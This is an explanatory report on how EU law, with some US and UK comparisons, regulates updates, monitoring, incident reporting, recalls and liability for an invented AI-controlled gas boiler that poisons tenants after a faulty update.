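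The Cyber Resilience Act has a nearly identical definition of substantial modification, and the Commission published guidance on it on 27 July 2026. The guidance is not binding, but Jones Day expects authorities and notified bodies to refer to it (*EU Cyber Resilience Act*, 2026). Linklaters, commenting on an earlier draft, wrote that whoever makes or commissions a substantial modification becomes the manufacturer. A landlord that hired a contractor to alter the boilers' software could therefore take on the manufacturer's cybersecurity duties as well as the AI Act's duties for providers.

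### Approving changes in advance

A new assessment every month would be impractical, and a maker that feared one might stop improving its model. The United States has a procedure for this problem in medical devices. In 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device itself. The maker can then make the changes in the plan without asking again. The FDA's guidance, which it finalised in December 2024 for devices with AI, recommends three parts. An invented plan for the boiler, written in that form, might look like this:

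- **Description of modifications.** The maker will retrain the combustion network monthly on readings from the same boiler model, and λ will stay between 1.25 and 1.40.
- **Modification protocol.** Each new version must pass 300 bench tests with a blocked intake without producing too much carbon monoxide. It then goes to 40 boilers before the rest, and the maker restores the old version if readings rise by more than a stated amount.
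- **Impact assessment.** The maker explains the benefits and risks of each change, and of all of them together, and how the protocol controls the risks.

The maker cannot release a version that fails the protocol. It needs a new application for a version outside the range, such as one that sets λ to 1.15, or for any change to what the device is for. The FDA also recommends that plans contain only a limited number of specific changes that the maker can test, so a general promise to improve the model would not follow this advice.

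The EU AI Act reaches a similar result with much less detail. Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that "continues to learn" are not substantial if the provider determined them in advance, had them assessed, and described them in the technical documentation. Retraining in the maker's cloud may not count as continued learning, because Recital 128 describes learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out", which fits a boiler that adjusts itself better than one that waits for an update. But the maker can rely on the general definition of a substantial modification, which excludes planned changes to any AI system. A strict notified body might reply that this reading would make the special rule for learning systems pointless.

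The bigger difference is who checks the plan and against what. FDA staff review the American plan against published recommendations. A notified body, which the maker pays, would review the boiler's plan, and the Act does not specify what tests or limits a plan must contain. Schnurr points out that providers can choose strategically how broadly to define the initial assessment. A plan that allowed λ anywhere from 1.10 to 1.40 would make the dangerous update count as a planned change. The most useful check for the notified body is therefore whether the boiler would be safe at every setting the plan allows.

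Schnurr suggests that the Commission's forthcoming guidelines include lists of changes that do and do not count, as existing guidance on medical software does. Numerical thresholds would also help where feasible.

Other countries regulate updates differently. Since 2020, Japan has let medical device makers agree a plan of future improvements with the regulator and then notify it of each one. In the EU, carmakers must have an approved system for managing software updates, and must get further approval for any update that affects what the authority approved. In China, carmakers must file updates with the authorities before sending them to cars. The government tightened this rule in 2025. Filing delays updates, but it means the authorities already have a record of each one if an accident happens.

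### Watching 400 boilers at once

Article 72 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to collect and analyse data on how the system performs throughout its lifetime, following a plan that forms part of the technical documentation. The European Union decided in July 2026 not to make a template for this plan compulsory. The Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027.

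Slow changes are the hardest to catch because no single household notices them. In an invented example, suppose a boiler's daily average carbon monoxide reading in the flue has a day-to-day standard deviation of 10 parts per million (ppm), and an update raises the reading by 3 ppm. In one flat, ordinary variation hides the rise. If the maker compares the day before the update with the day after it in all 400 flats, each difference has a standard deviation of 10 × √2, or about 14 ppm. The average of the 400 differences has a standard error of 14/√400, or 0.7 ppm. A rise of 3 ppm is more than four standard errors, which chance would almost never produce.

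That comparison can still miss drift. If each update adds 0.5 ppm, every monthly check shows a rise of less than one standard error, and nobody investigates. After 24 updates the reading is 12 ppm higher. The maker should compare each version with the one that the notified body assessed, as well as with its predecessor. Weather complicates this comparison, because a cold night shifts all 400 readings together. Leaving a few dozen boilers on the original version, spread across the same buildings, would allow a fair comparison.

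Sending an update to a small group first catches common faults but not rare ones. If a version causes a dangerous failure in one boiler in 1,000 each month, a week's trial in 40 flats has only about a 1% chance of revealing it.

The maker's monitoring relies on the same flue sensors as the boiler itself, so a sensor that reads low would cause errors in both. A gas engineer takes an independent reading with a separate analyser at the yearly visit, but this helps the maker only if the figures reach it. The AI Act requires deployers to pass on relevant information under the maker's instructions, so the maker could ask for the figures there.

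Even good monitoring detects only what the maker chose to measure. Mild poisoning gives tenants headaches and nausea, which they or their doctors may mistake for flu. If a maker asked the association to forward every complaint of headaches in heated flats, many would have other causes, but the maker could check whether the complaints clustered after an update.

### Three incidents on one Monday

This timeline is invented and assumes that the boiler went on sale after August 2028, when the AI Act's rules for high-risk products begin to apply. Article 73, the Act's rule on reporting serious incidents, already applies, but no boiler counts as high-risk until the classification rules apply too.

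- **Thursday 1 November 2029, at night.** An update lowers λ from 1.30 to 1.15 in 400 flats.
- **Sunday 4 November.** Leaves block the air intake of the boiler in flat 212. The occupancy model marks the flat as empty and holds back the alert. The tenant's sister goes to hospital with carbon monoxide poisoning.
- **Monday 5 November, 10:00.** The association tells the maker about the poisoning. At the same time, the maker's security staff discover that an intruder has used a flaw in the boiler's remote service function to copy the occupancy estimates for all 400 flats.

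The association has to inform the maker immediately. The Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 takes this to mean within 24 hours, according to Taylor Wessing (2025). The maker then has to send several reports:

| What happened | Law | Who receives the report | Deadline | In this case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | AI Act, Article 73 | Market surveillance authority where it happened | As soon as a link to the AI is established or reasonably likely, and within 15 days (10 for a death) | 20 November at the latest |
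| Poisoning | General Product Safety Regulation | National authority, through the EU's Safety Business Gateway | Without undue delay | No fixed date |
| Boilers that present a risk | Gas Appliances Regulation | National authorities wherever the maker sold them | Immediately | 5 November |
| Security flaw in use by an attacker | Cyber Resilience Act | National cybersecurity response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | Early warning in 24 hours, details in 72 hours, final report 14 days after a fix is available | 6 November, 10:00; 8 November, 10:00; 23 November if the fix is ready on the 9th |
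| Data leak | GDPR | Data protection authority | 72 hours, unless a risk to people is unlikely | 8 November, 10:00 |
| Data leak | GDPR | The people concerned, if the risk to them is high | Without undue delay | No fixed date |

The event that put someone in hospital has the longest reporting deadline, at 15 days. This makes some sense because 15 days is only the outer limit, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* page shows that the maker can send an incomplete first report and follow it with a full one. Investigating a poisoning also takes longer than confirming that someone has copied a file. But a maker could misuse the time by being slow to look for a link between the AI system and the harm, since the duty to report "immediately" starts only when a link is at least reasonably likely.

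The ten-day deadline for reporting a death runs from the day the maker learned of the "serious incident". If that was 5 November and the sister died on 16 November, the deadline would have passed before she died. The sensible reading is that the ten days run from the day the maker learned of the death.

The maker might argue that leaves blocking the intake caused the poisoning, not its AI. Latham & Watkins reports that the draft guidance also counts indirect harm, and Article 73 covers incidents to which a system "directly or indirectly" leads. Holding back the alert should therefore be enough to bring the incident under Article 73, even without the change to λ.

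The reporting limit falls to two days for a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Makers of medical devices report injuries under medical device law, which has the same limits of 15 and 10 days, and report only breaches of fundamental rights under Article 73. Boilers have no such exemption, so their makers report a poisoning under both the AI Act and product safety law.

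The maker must report the security flaw only because an attacker was using it. If the maker's staff had found it first, they would have had to fix it but not notify the government. The reporting duty has applied since 11 September 2026 and also covers products sold before the Cyber Resilience Act's other rules begin in December 2027.

The leak probably puts tenants at high risk, because a list of when flats are empty is useful to burglars. The maker and the association are probably joint controllers, so they should have agreed beforehand who would tell the regulator and the tenants. Under the Commission's 2025 proposal to reform data law, controllers would have to report only high-risk breaches and would have 96 hours to do so. The maker would still have to report this leak, but it would have an extra day.

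### Fixing the boilers without destroying the evidence

Article 20 of the AI Act requires a provider that has reason to think its system does not comply to correct, withdraw, disable or recall it immediately. For the boiler, the quickest correction is to switch every unit to the fixed program that holds λ at 1.30. The maker can switch each online boiler within minutes.

Under Article 73, the maker must tell the authorities before its investigation alters the AI system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. A short notice is enough, so the maker need not leave a dangerous model running while lawyers draft a report. On Monday morning the maker should save a copy of the model and the logs from flat 212, tell the authority what it is about to do, and then switch the boilers over. It should also keep that flat's boiler off the network and hold back its security patch until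 someone has copied its memory.

Some boilers will not respond. If 12 of the 400 are offline, someone has to visit those flats, and the maker needs the addresses, which the association may have. In a block of flats this takes a day. It would be much harder for a maker that sold 200,000 boilers through shops and installers, as it was for Nest in 2014 with owners who had never connected their smoke alarms.

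In EU product safety law, a "recall" means getting the product back from consumers. In the US it also covers repairs at home and remote fixes, which is why American recall lists contain so many software updates. For EU recalls, the General Product Safety Regulation requires the maker to directly contact every consumer it can identify. The recall notice may not use words that play down the risk, such as "voluntary" or "precautionary". The maker must normally offer at least two of three remedies, which are repair, replacement and a refund. If a heating device is recalled in winter, a tenant also needs a temporary heater while it is being repaired.

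The authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of the maker's report and must notify the Commission immediately. Article 73 does not require anyone to publish the report, so a landlord with the same boilers in another city might hear nothing unless a recall or a public warning follows.

### Reporting in the United States and Britain

Three American rules show other ways to decide when a company has to report:

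| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA's crash-reporting order, as amended in June 2025 | A crash that kills someone, sends someone to hospital, involves a pedestrian or cyclist, or sets off an airbag, if automated driving or advanced driver assistance was on within 30 seconds before it | 5 days |
| FDA medical device reports | A death, a serious injury, or a malfunction that could cause one if it happened again | 30 days, or 5 working days if urgent action is needed |
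| CPSC reports on consumer products | Information suggesting a defect that could create a substantial hazard | 24 hours |

Under NHTSA's order, a company reports a crash because the system was on, whatever the cause and even if another driver was at fault. Under Article 73, the maker first judges whether its AI is connected with the harm, and it has an interest in finding no connection. A boiler rule modelled on NHTSA's order would require a report of every carbon monoxide poisoning in a home where the AI was controlling combustion. Some reports would be irrelevant, but investigators would learn about cases where the maker saw no link.

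Such reports are also easy to misread, as the American crash data show. The order does not require companies to report how far their cars drive, so the totals cannot show which system is safer. A carmaker whose cars report crashes automatically will also learn of more crashes than one that waits for customers to call. For the same reason, a boiler maker with good monitoring would look worse than a careless competitor.

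The FDA's rule covers near misses, but Article 73 of the AI Act mostly does not. If the tenant's sister had woken with a headache and opened a window, the AI Act would probably not require a report, although gas appliance law would still require the maker to act on a dangerous boiler. Britain has no equivalent of Article 73, but since June 2025 medical device makers there have had to report serious incidents within 15 days.

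### What recalls show

In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), Lee, Patel and colleagues checked the FDA's recall records for 950 AI-enabled devices it had authorised by November 2024. They found 182 recalls of 60 devices, about 6% of the devices they checked. The most common causes were wrong diagnoses or measurements, followed by devices that worked late or not at all. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and most of the recalled devices had no clinical validation.

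The 6% is a poor guide to how often AI boilers would fail. About three quarters of the devices on the FDA's list analyse medical images, and a doctor usually looks at the result before anyone acts on it. Many are not connected devices. Some recalls may also have nothing to do with the AI, because a recall for a cracked housing counts the same as one for a bad model.

The finding on timing applies better here. If many faults appear in the first year of use, a maker should watch most closely just after launch and, if it retrains the model monthly, after each retraining. The link between recalls and missing clinical validation also seems relevant, since such validation tests a product in realistic use, but it is a correlation. Publicly traded companies made about half of the devices and accounted for more than 90% of the recalls, possibly because they sell more units and receive more complaints.

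Recalls of connected diabetes products are closer to the boiler, since these products take readings from a sensor and can act on them:

| Product | Fault | Harm reported | Was AI the cause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abbott glucose sensors (2025) | Readings lower than the true level | 860 serious injuries and seven deaths by January 2026 | No, the sensors were faulty |
| Tandem's iPhone app for its insulin pump (2024) | The app kept crashing and restarting, which drained the pump's battery until insulin stopped | 224 injuries, no deaths | No, an ordinary software error |
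| Insulet's Android app for its Omnipod 5 pump (2023) | The app could drop a leading decimal point, so a dose of .5 units became 5 | Two reports of harm | No, an ordinary software error |

These figures count reports, which do not prove that the fault caused each injury, and the products have very different numbers of users. They still suggest where to look, because more of the reported harm was linked to sensors and the connections between parts than to any decision-making model. A regulator that examined only the boiler's neural network would miss faults in the flue sensor, the phone app that delivers the alert and the thermostat's battery.

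There is too little evidence to conclude that learned models are safer. Few home products have yet let one control something dangerous, and a faulty model may be harder to recognise afterwards than a flat battery. The FDA's recall notices usually describe the fault in a sentence or two, which is not enough to tell a badly trained model from a badly written program.

### Faults between two makers' devices

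Some faults arise from the interaction between products. Schnurr gives the example of a hospital with four AI systems from different vendors. One estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and another uses that estimate to decide how sensitive its alarms should be on the ward. The first vendor then recalibrates its model on newer patients, under a change plan that covers the update. The model becomes more accurate, but the same score now indicates a different level of risk, so the ward system may set its alarms wrongly even though nobody has changed it.

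Neither system has undergone a substantial modification, so neither vendor needs a new assessment. The same could happen to the boiler if the association bought smart thermostats from another company. To save battery, the thermostat's maker might change its product to report the room temperature every 15 minutes instead of every minute. The boiler's occupancy model, which was trained on minute-by-minute changes, would then mark more occupied flats as empty. Each company's charts could still look normal, because each company measures only its own product.

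In diabetes care, sensors from one company already feed insulin pumps from another. If a sensor reads too low, a pump working as designed will reduce the insulin. Phones add a third company, and the FDA's 2025 warning about missed diabetes alerts listed phone operating system updates among the possible causes.

The AI Act partly covers this problem. Article 72 requires monitoring to include, where relevant, how a system interacts with other AI systems. This requirement does not cover interactions with a thermostat without AI, and the thermostat maker has no duty to warn the boiler maker about the new reporting interval. The rule requiring written agreements between providers and their suppliers does not cover the thermostat maker, because it supplies the landlord, not the boiler maker.

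The boiler maker can protect itself by checking its inputs. If readings arrive less often than the model was designed for, the boiler should stop estimating occupancy and send every alert. Makers could also agree to announce changes to shared data in advance, as software companies often do for their programming interfaces. Until they do, only the association knows which devices it has connected, and it probably lacks the staff to test them together.

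### When the service ends before the device

Boilers commonly last 15 years and may outlast the company that trains their AI model or runs their servers. In October 2025 Google ended support for its earliest Nest thermostats, the first of which went on sale in 2011. Owners could still control the heating by hand but lost updates and control by phone. Second Sight, which made a retinal implant called the Argus II, nearly collapsed in 2020 and stopped supporting it. *IEEE Spectrum* reported in 2022 that this left some of the more than 350 users with implants that nobody would repair. Unlike the thermostat owners, they could not count on a device that still worked or easily buy another.

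The Cyber Resilience Act generally requires makers to provide security updates for at least five years. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) covers the Commission's guidance on these support periods. The period should also reflect how long people can expect to use the product, so five years would be hard to justify for a boiler. When it sells the product, the maker must state the month and year support ends. Before going out of business, it must warn the authorities and, as far as possible, the users.

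These rules concern security, so a maker could keep patching the network software until 2044 but stop retraining, monitoring or even running the occupancy model long before then. The AI Act requires monitoring throughout a system's lifetime but does not specify how to shut a system down. If the servers shut down, the boiler may keep using a model trained on data from when its sensors were newer, and alerts that went through the cloud may stop without anyone noticing.

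A safe shutdown needs a last update while the servers still work. For the boiler, this update would switch combustion to the fixed program, send carbon monoxide alarms to a siren in the flat instead of a phone, and turn off the remote connection so attackers cannot use it later. The maker would then ask the association to confirm that each boiler had received the update, and delete the occupancy data not needed for a claim. The association should write all this into the purchase contract and require the last update to be ready and tested before the first boiler arrives, because a maker running out of money will not have engineers to spare for it.

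## Who pays for harm under EU law

Switching every boiler back to the fixed program protects the other tenants, but people already in hospital need compensation. The main EU law for their claims is *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive, which replaces one from 1985. It holds manufacturers strictly liable for defective products and applies to products that first reach the market after 8 December 2026. Governments must turn a directive into national law, so claimants sue under the national version.

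The following claim and its figures are invented. On the November night in 2029 when carbon monoxide put the sister in hospital, the same gas poisoned the tenant of flat 212, who had come home late and fallen asleep. The tenant survived with lasting memory damage and can no longer work. The loss is 900,000 euros, made up of 560,000 in earnings, 220,000 in treatment and care, and 120,000 for pain and suffering.

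### What counts as a product, and as damage

Lawyers argued for years over whether software was a product under the 1985 rules. The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) settles this in Article 4, which includes software in the definition of a product. The recitals add that software is a product whether it runs on the device or in the cloud, and that the provider of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. The boiler's combustion network is therefore both a component of the boiler and a product in its own right.

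The occupancy model in the cloud is a "related service", meaning a digital service without which the product could not perform one of its functions. If the maker supplies it or consents to its supply, it counts as a component too. An ordinary internet connection is not a component, so the boiler maker is not liable for a broadband failure. But a court could find the boiler itself defective if it becomes dangerous whenever the connection drops.

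Open-source software developed or supplied outside any business is exempt. If a boiler maker builds a volunteer's free code library into its product, the maker, not the volunteer, is liable to the tenant for faults in the library.

Article 6 covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the destruction of private data. The tenant can therefore claim the 780,000 euros in lost earnings and care costs anywhere in the EU. Whether the tenant can also claim the 120,000 euros for pain and suffering depends on national law, and German law allows it. If a health insurer has already paid for some of the treatment, it can take over that part of the claim. The sister has the same rights as the tenant, because Article 5 protects any natural person, not only the buyer or user.

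### Whether the boiler is defective

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The test is what the public at large may expect, so it does not matter how much this particular tenant knew about boilers. The court considers all the circumstances, and several of those listed in the article fit the boiler closely:

| Circumstance in Article 7 | In the tenant's case |
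|---|---|
| Ability to keep learning or gain new features after sale | The retrained network chose an air ratio of 1.15 |
| Foreseeable effects of other connected products | A thermostat that reports less often can make the occupancy model mistake an occupied flat for an empty one |
| Failure of a product whose purpose is to prevent harm | The alert did not sound |
| Needs of the intended users | Some of the association's tenants are frail |
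| Recalls and similar measures | The maker switched all the boilers to the fixed program |
| When the product left the maker's control | The maker could still update the boiler in November 2029, so the court looks at its safety then |

According to the recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes, even if nobody programmed it. Warnings do not protect the manufacturer much either, because a sentence in the manual about keeping the intake free of leaves does not make an unsafe boiler safe.

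Under the directive, a better version of a product does not by itself prove that the old one was defective, and a recall creates no presumption of a defect. The maker can therefore restore the old air ratio without conceding the case, though the court may consider that step along with the other circumstances.

Under the recitals, a court can treat a product with especially high safety expectations, such as a life-sustaining medical device, as defective because it belongs to the same series as one already proven defective. If courts applied that reasoning to boilers running the same model version, testing one boiler could be enough for all 400 flats. But they may not, because a boiler is unlike the life-sustaining device in the recital's example.

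### Whom the tenant can sue

Under Article 8, the manufacturer is the first party liable. The model supplier is also liable if a defect in its network made the boiler defective. If the boiler maker is based outside the EU, the tenant can sue the importer or the maker's authorised representative in the EU. If neither exists, the company that stores and ships the boiler is liable.

A wholesaler or shop is liable only if it cannot name a responsible company in the EU, or its own supplier, within a month of the tenant's request. The same rule applies to an online marketplace if it presents the sale in a way that would make an average consumer think the platform is the seller or controls the seller.

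The housing association is not a manufacturer unless it puts its own brand on the boilers or substantially modifies them without the maker's consent and puts them back into use. The directive does not normally cover the installer either, because its recitals exempt people whose repairs or other work do not substantially modify a product. The Bundesrat, which represents Germany's states, wanted the German statute to explicitly exempt installation and maintenance because it expected injured consumers to turn to the local tradesperson first. An installer who does careless work can still owe compensation under ordinary fault rules.

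### Getting the evidence and using it

The tenant knows little more than that the boiler produced carbon monoxide. Under Article 9, a claimant who presents enough facts to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. A hospital blood test and the gas engineer's report on the blocked intake should be enough. The tenant could then ask for the model versions, the readings from flat 212 and the tests the maker ran before releasing the update.

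The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets, for instance by closing a hearing or restricting who sees a document. It can also require the maker to present the evidence in an understandable form. According to the recitals, the evidence includes new documents that the maker compiles from existing data, such as a table of the air ratio in each flat before and after the update.

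National laws already differ on this point. Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, reports that Denmark's draft expressly lets courts order a party to create such new documents, while Finland's lets them decide only how a party presents existing evidence. A Finnish tenant might receive millions of raw readings and have to pay an expert to sort them.

German business groups oppose the whole mechanism. DIHK's *Stellungnahme Regierungsentwurf für ein Gesetz zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), a position paper from the German chambers of commerce, objects that it contradicts basic principles of German civil procedure and that companies will have to prepare elaborate documentation to guard against fishing for evidence. That documentation is a real cost for a maker of simple products, but the objection is weaker for the boiler, because the AI Act will already require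 its maker to keep most of the relevant files.

The directive's disclosure rules also have a gap for claimants, because they cover evidence held by the defendant but leave evidence held by third parties to national law. The tenant may not be able to obtain the association's maintenance records if they sue only the maker.

The tenant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but Article 10 offers several rebuttable presumptions:

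- The court presumes a defect if the maker fails to disclose the evidence, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage in normal use.
- It presumes that an established defect caused the damage if the damage is typical of that defect. Carbon monoxide poisoning is typical of a boiler that burns gas with too little air.
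- It presumes the defect, the link or both if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that what is missing is likely.

The recitals give an exploding glass bottle as an example of an obvious malfunction. The maker would reply that its boiler worked as designed, so the tenant may need the presumption for excessive difficulty instead. The tenant would have to argue that proof is too hard, but would not have to explain how the network works or why that makes the case difficult.

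The lower standard can change the outcome of a case. If an expert put the chance that the update caused the poisoning at 65%, the tenant would lose under the standard German courts normally apply, which is something close to practical certainty. With the presumption, 65% should count as likely, and the maker would have to disprove the link.

A claimant with a good expert might not need the presumption. In a bench test, the expert can block the intake equally on two identical boilers, one running the old version and one the new. If only the new version produces carbon monoxide, the leaves would not have poisoned anyone without the update.

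### Defences, and why updates defeat the main one

A maker can avoid liability under Article 11 by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it put the product on the market. Article 11(2) removes this defence if the defect comes from software, an update, a related service, a substantial modification or the lack of an update needed for safety, as long as the cause is within the maker's control. Without that exception, the boiler's maker would have a strong defence, because the boiler left the factory with the air ratio at 1.30.

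Control lasts as long as the maker is able to supply updates, even if it never sends one. A maker could therefore shorten its exposure to liability by cutting off remote access early, although the support period required by the Cyber Resilience Act limits this. The maker may have a better argument about the 12 boilers that were offline when it sent the correction. The directive's recitals relieve a manufacturer if the owner fails to install a safety update it supplied, but a landlord can hardly install an update it does not know about.

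Another defence covers defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific and technical knowledge available while the product was under the maker's control. Arguing that nobody can foresee everything a neural network will do would be weak here, since engineers have long known that less excess air leaves less margin if the intake is blocked. The defence could succeed where a network fails in an entirely new way, but countries can exclude it, as Finland does.

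Compliance with the law is a defence only if complying caused the defect. No law required an air ratio of 1.15, so the maker cannot rely on this defence, even with a certificate from the notified body. The model supplier has a defence if the fault lies in the boiler's design or in the maker's instructions to the supplier, so it may owe nothing if the maker told it to set the network's target at 1.15.

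Under Article 13, the maker also cannot reduce the payment on the grounds that someone else, such as the installer or the association, contributed to the harm by an act or omission. It can reduce the payment if the tenant was at fault, for example by taping over a vent after a warning. That is why the defendant, too, can ask the court to order disclosure.

### Dividing 900,000 euros

If several companies are liable under the directive, the tenant can recover full compensation from any one of them (joint and several liability). The company that pays can then claim part of the money back from the others (recourse), and national law determines the shares.

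Suppose the maker lowered the air ratio without repeating its blocked-intake tests, a bug made the supplier's retraining software ignore dangerous readings, and the installer forgot the mesh that keeps leaves out of the intake. A court finds the maker and supplier liable under the directive and the installer liable for carelessness, and divides responsibility 60:30:10. The table shows who finally bears the loss, rounded to the nearest thousand euros. The figures follow the German approach, in which the remaining parties cover an insolvent party's share in proportion to their own.

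| Situation | Maker | Supplier | Installer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone can pay | 540,000 | 270,000 | 90,000 |
| The supplier is insolvent | 771,000 | 0 | 129,000 |
| The supplier is a small company and the maker agreed not to claim from it | 810,000 | 0 | 90,000 |
| The maker is insolvent | 0 | 675,000 | 225,000 |

The tenant receives 900,000 euros in every row. The companies, not the injured person, bear the risk that one of them has gone bankrupt. In the last row, a missing piece of mesh costs a heating firm 225,000 euros, which is why an installer's liability depends so much on its insurance.

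The third row reflects Article 12(2), which recognises such agreements for suppliers of software components that were micro or small enterprises when they put their software on the market. The tenant can still sue the supplier directly. Germany's and Slovakia's drafts left the rule out. According to Inside Privacy, the German government considered it unnecessary because contract law already allows companies to waive recourse.

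### The same boiler, sold a day earlier

The 1985 rules continue to apply to products that reached the market before 9 December 2026. The date that counts is when the maker first supplied the individual boiler for distribution or use, so two boilers installed side by side could fall under different rules. For example, a unit that went to a wholesaler on 8 December stays under the old rules even if an installer fits it the following March.

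| | Supplied on 8 December 2026 | Supplied on 9 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud model and later updates | Unclear whether they are products | Products or components |
| Date for judging safety | When the boiler reached the market | While the maker can still update it |
| Maker's documents | Whatever national procedure offers | Disclosure by court order |
| Proof of defect and cause | Tenant, without the new presumptions | Tenant, with the presumptions |
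| Private property damage | Only above 500 euros | Any amount |
| Cap on injuries from one defect | Allowed | None |

According to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*, removing the threshold and the caps substantially reduces the economic barriers to suing. Germany capped total compensation for injuries from the same defect at 85 million euros. If an update hurt 95 people as badly as the tenant, their claims would exceed that cap, and they would have to share the shortfall.

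The date for judging safety works against the tenant. The old boiler was safe when it left the factory, so the maker can defeat the strict claim by showing that an update introduced the defect three years later. The tenant would have a better chance if the boiler could already hold back alerts when the maker sold it, because the defect would then have existed from the start.

The tenant could also sue the maker for carelessness under national law. German courts have made this easier since a 1968 ruling on a contaminated poultry vaccine. Once the claimant proves that a defect in the maker's area of responsibility caused the harm, the maker has to show that it was not careless. German makers must also monitor how their products perform after sale. But the tenant still has to prove the defect, and that it caused the harm, without the directive's presumptions. If lawyers put the tenant's chance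 of winning at 90% under the new rules and 50% under the old, the same injury is worth about 810,000 and 450,000 euros respectively in settlement talks.

The tenant may still have a claim because of the update. According to the recitals, a substantially modified product counts as new, and a software modification takes effect when it is made. If lowering the air ratio to 1.15 was a substantial modification, the tenant can argue that the old boiler came under the new directive on 1 November 2029. The courts will have to settle this, because the argument rests on recitals and the article that defines "putting into service" covers only products that were not on the market before. A maker that had a wide range of air ratios approved in advance could contest the argument more easily, since the change would have been planned.

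Someone harmed by a defective product has three years to sue from when they learned, or should have learned, of the damage, the defect and the company responsible. The right to compensation ends ten years after the product reached the market, or after 25 years if the injury was slow to appear. A substantial modification restarts the ten-year period.

### Which countries have passed the new law

Member states had until 9 December 2026 to pass the necessary laws. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's summer survey, listed three that had done so. Hungary's parliament passed its law in December 2025, Lithuania's followed in June 2026, and Croatia amended its law in July. Twelve other states had draft laws, and seven had taken initial steps. The firm knew of no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain.

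Germany followed in the autumn. The Bundestag was due to vote on the government bill on 8 October (Hausding, 2026, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*), and a press release published the next day, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), confirms that the bill passed. The official gazette published the law on 27 October (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*). Austria's justice ministry sent a draft to parliament only on 23 October, and by 4 December the government had still not introduced a bill.

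If a country misses the deadline, an injured person there cannot rely directly on the directive in a claim against a private company. National courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as possible, and the person may be able to sue the state for losses caused by the delay, but neither is much help to someone who needs care now.

The directive generally bars countries from offering more or less protection than it does, but their laws will still differ. Finland and Sweden proposed wording that may make the presumption for complex cases easier to obtain, and Reed Smith doubts whether the directive allows this. Jones Day reports that Sweden thinks the presumptions in effect reverse the burden of proof, which the EU's legislators said they wanted to avoid. Denmark's draft makes distributors liable for carelessness unless they prove they were careful.

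### Losses outside the directive

The directive compensates only people, so the housing association cannot use it to recover the cost of replacing 400 boilers and has to rely on its purchase contract. Bloomberg Law's *EU’s New Rules Clarify AI Liability for Consumer Damages* makes the same point about companies in general. The directive also does not cover property that someone uses only for work, such as a tenant's studio equipment. It does cover a laptop used for both work and family photographs, but not the loss of work files on it.

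The directive also excludes pure economic loss, meaning financial loss without injury or damage to property. If a translator in flat 118 lost a contract because the heating was off for three days, they could not claim for it under the directive, but they might be able to under national contract or tenancy law.

For privacy breaches, anyone who suffers damage because a company broke the GDPR can claim compensation under Article 82 from the controller, and in some cases from the processor. A company avoids liability only by proving that it was not responsible in any way for the event that caused the damage. If the maker and the association are both responsible, the tenants can claim the full amount from either, and whichever pays can recover the other's share.

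The tenants would use this route to claim compensation for the occupancy estimates an intruder copied. In May 2023, in a case about the Austrian postal service, the EU's Court of Justice held that claimants must show damage as well as a breach of the GDPR, though the damage need not be serious. That December, in a case about the hacking of Bulgaria's tax agency, the Court accepted that a well-founded fear of data misuse can count as damage. It also held that the controller must prove its security was adequate.

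Payments may be small. In 2024 Germany's Federal Court of Justice suggested that about 100 euros could be appropriate for the mere loss of control over data that strangers had collected from Facebook. At that rate, the 400 tenants would receive 40,000 euros in total. A tenant could claim much more if they could show that burglars had used the list to empty their flat.

Article 82 might also let the tenant claim for the poisoning. The GDPR requires personal data to be accurate, and the maker acted on a wrong estimate that the tenant was away. If a court accepted that this inaccuracy broke the GDPR and caused the injury, the tenant could claim the 900,000 euros from either joint controller, including the association. The case would be unusual, and a company would argue that the GDPR protects privacy rather than physical safety, but Article 82 does not limit the kinds of material damage it covers.

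### Proving that the housing association was careless

The directive does not affect national fault-based claims. To win such a claim, the tenant would have to show that the association owed a duty of care, breached it, and thereby caused the poisoning. From August 2028, courts will be able to judge the association's conduct against its oversight duties under Article 26 of the AI Act.

If the claim were that the manager should not have agreed to postpone the service in flat 212, the association would probably win by arguing that it reasonably relied on the maker's advice. The association would look careless if the boiler had reported a weak air supply on Saturday and nobody read the message because no one covered weekends. But the tenant would still have to prove that someone reading the message would have acted in time, and the evidence is on the association's computers. The directive's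 disclosure rules and presumptions do not apply to this claim.

Under German tenancy law, a landlord is liable without fault for a defect that the flat already had when the lease began. Tenants who signed after the dangerous update could use this rule, while their neighbours with older leases would have to prove fault. However, many standard leases exclude the rule.

### Why the Commission dropped the AI Liability Directive

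In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second directive, the AI Liability Directive, to help with claims like the one against the association. It would have let courts order providers and deployers of high-risk AI to disclose evidence. It would also have created a rebuttable presumption of causation. If the tenant proved that the association had broken a duty of care meant to prevent such harm, and if that failure had probably influenced what the AI did or failed to do, the court would have presumed that the failure caused the AI's act or omission. The tenant would still have had to show that the AI's output, or its failure to produce one, led to the poisoning.

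The Commission announced the withdrawal in its 2025 work programme, saying it foresaw no agreement among the lawmakers. It was also cutting regulation in general, and *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the withdrawal as part of a drive to simplify EU law and make the bloc more competitive.

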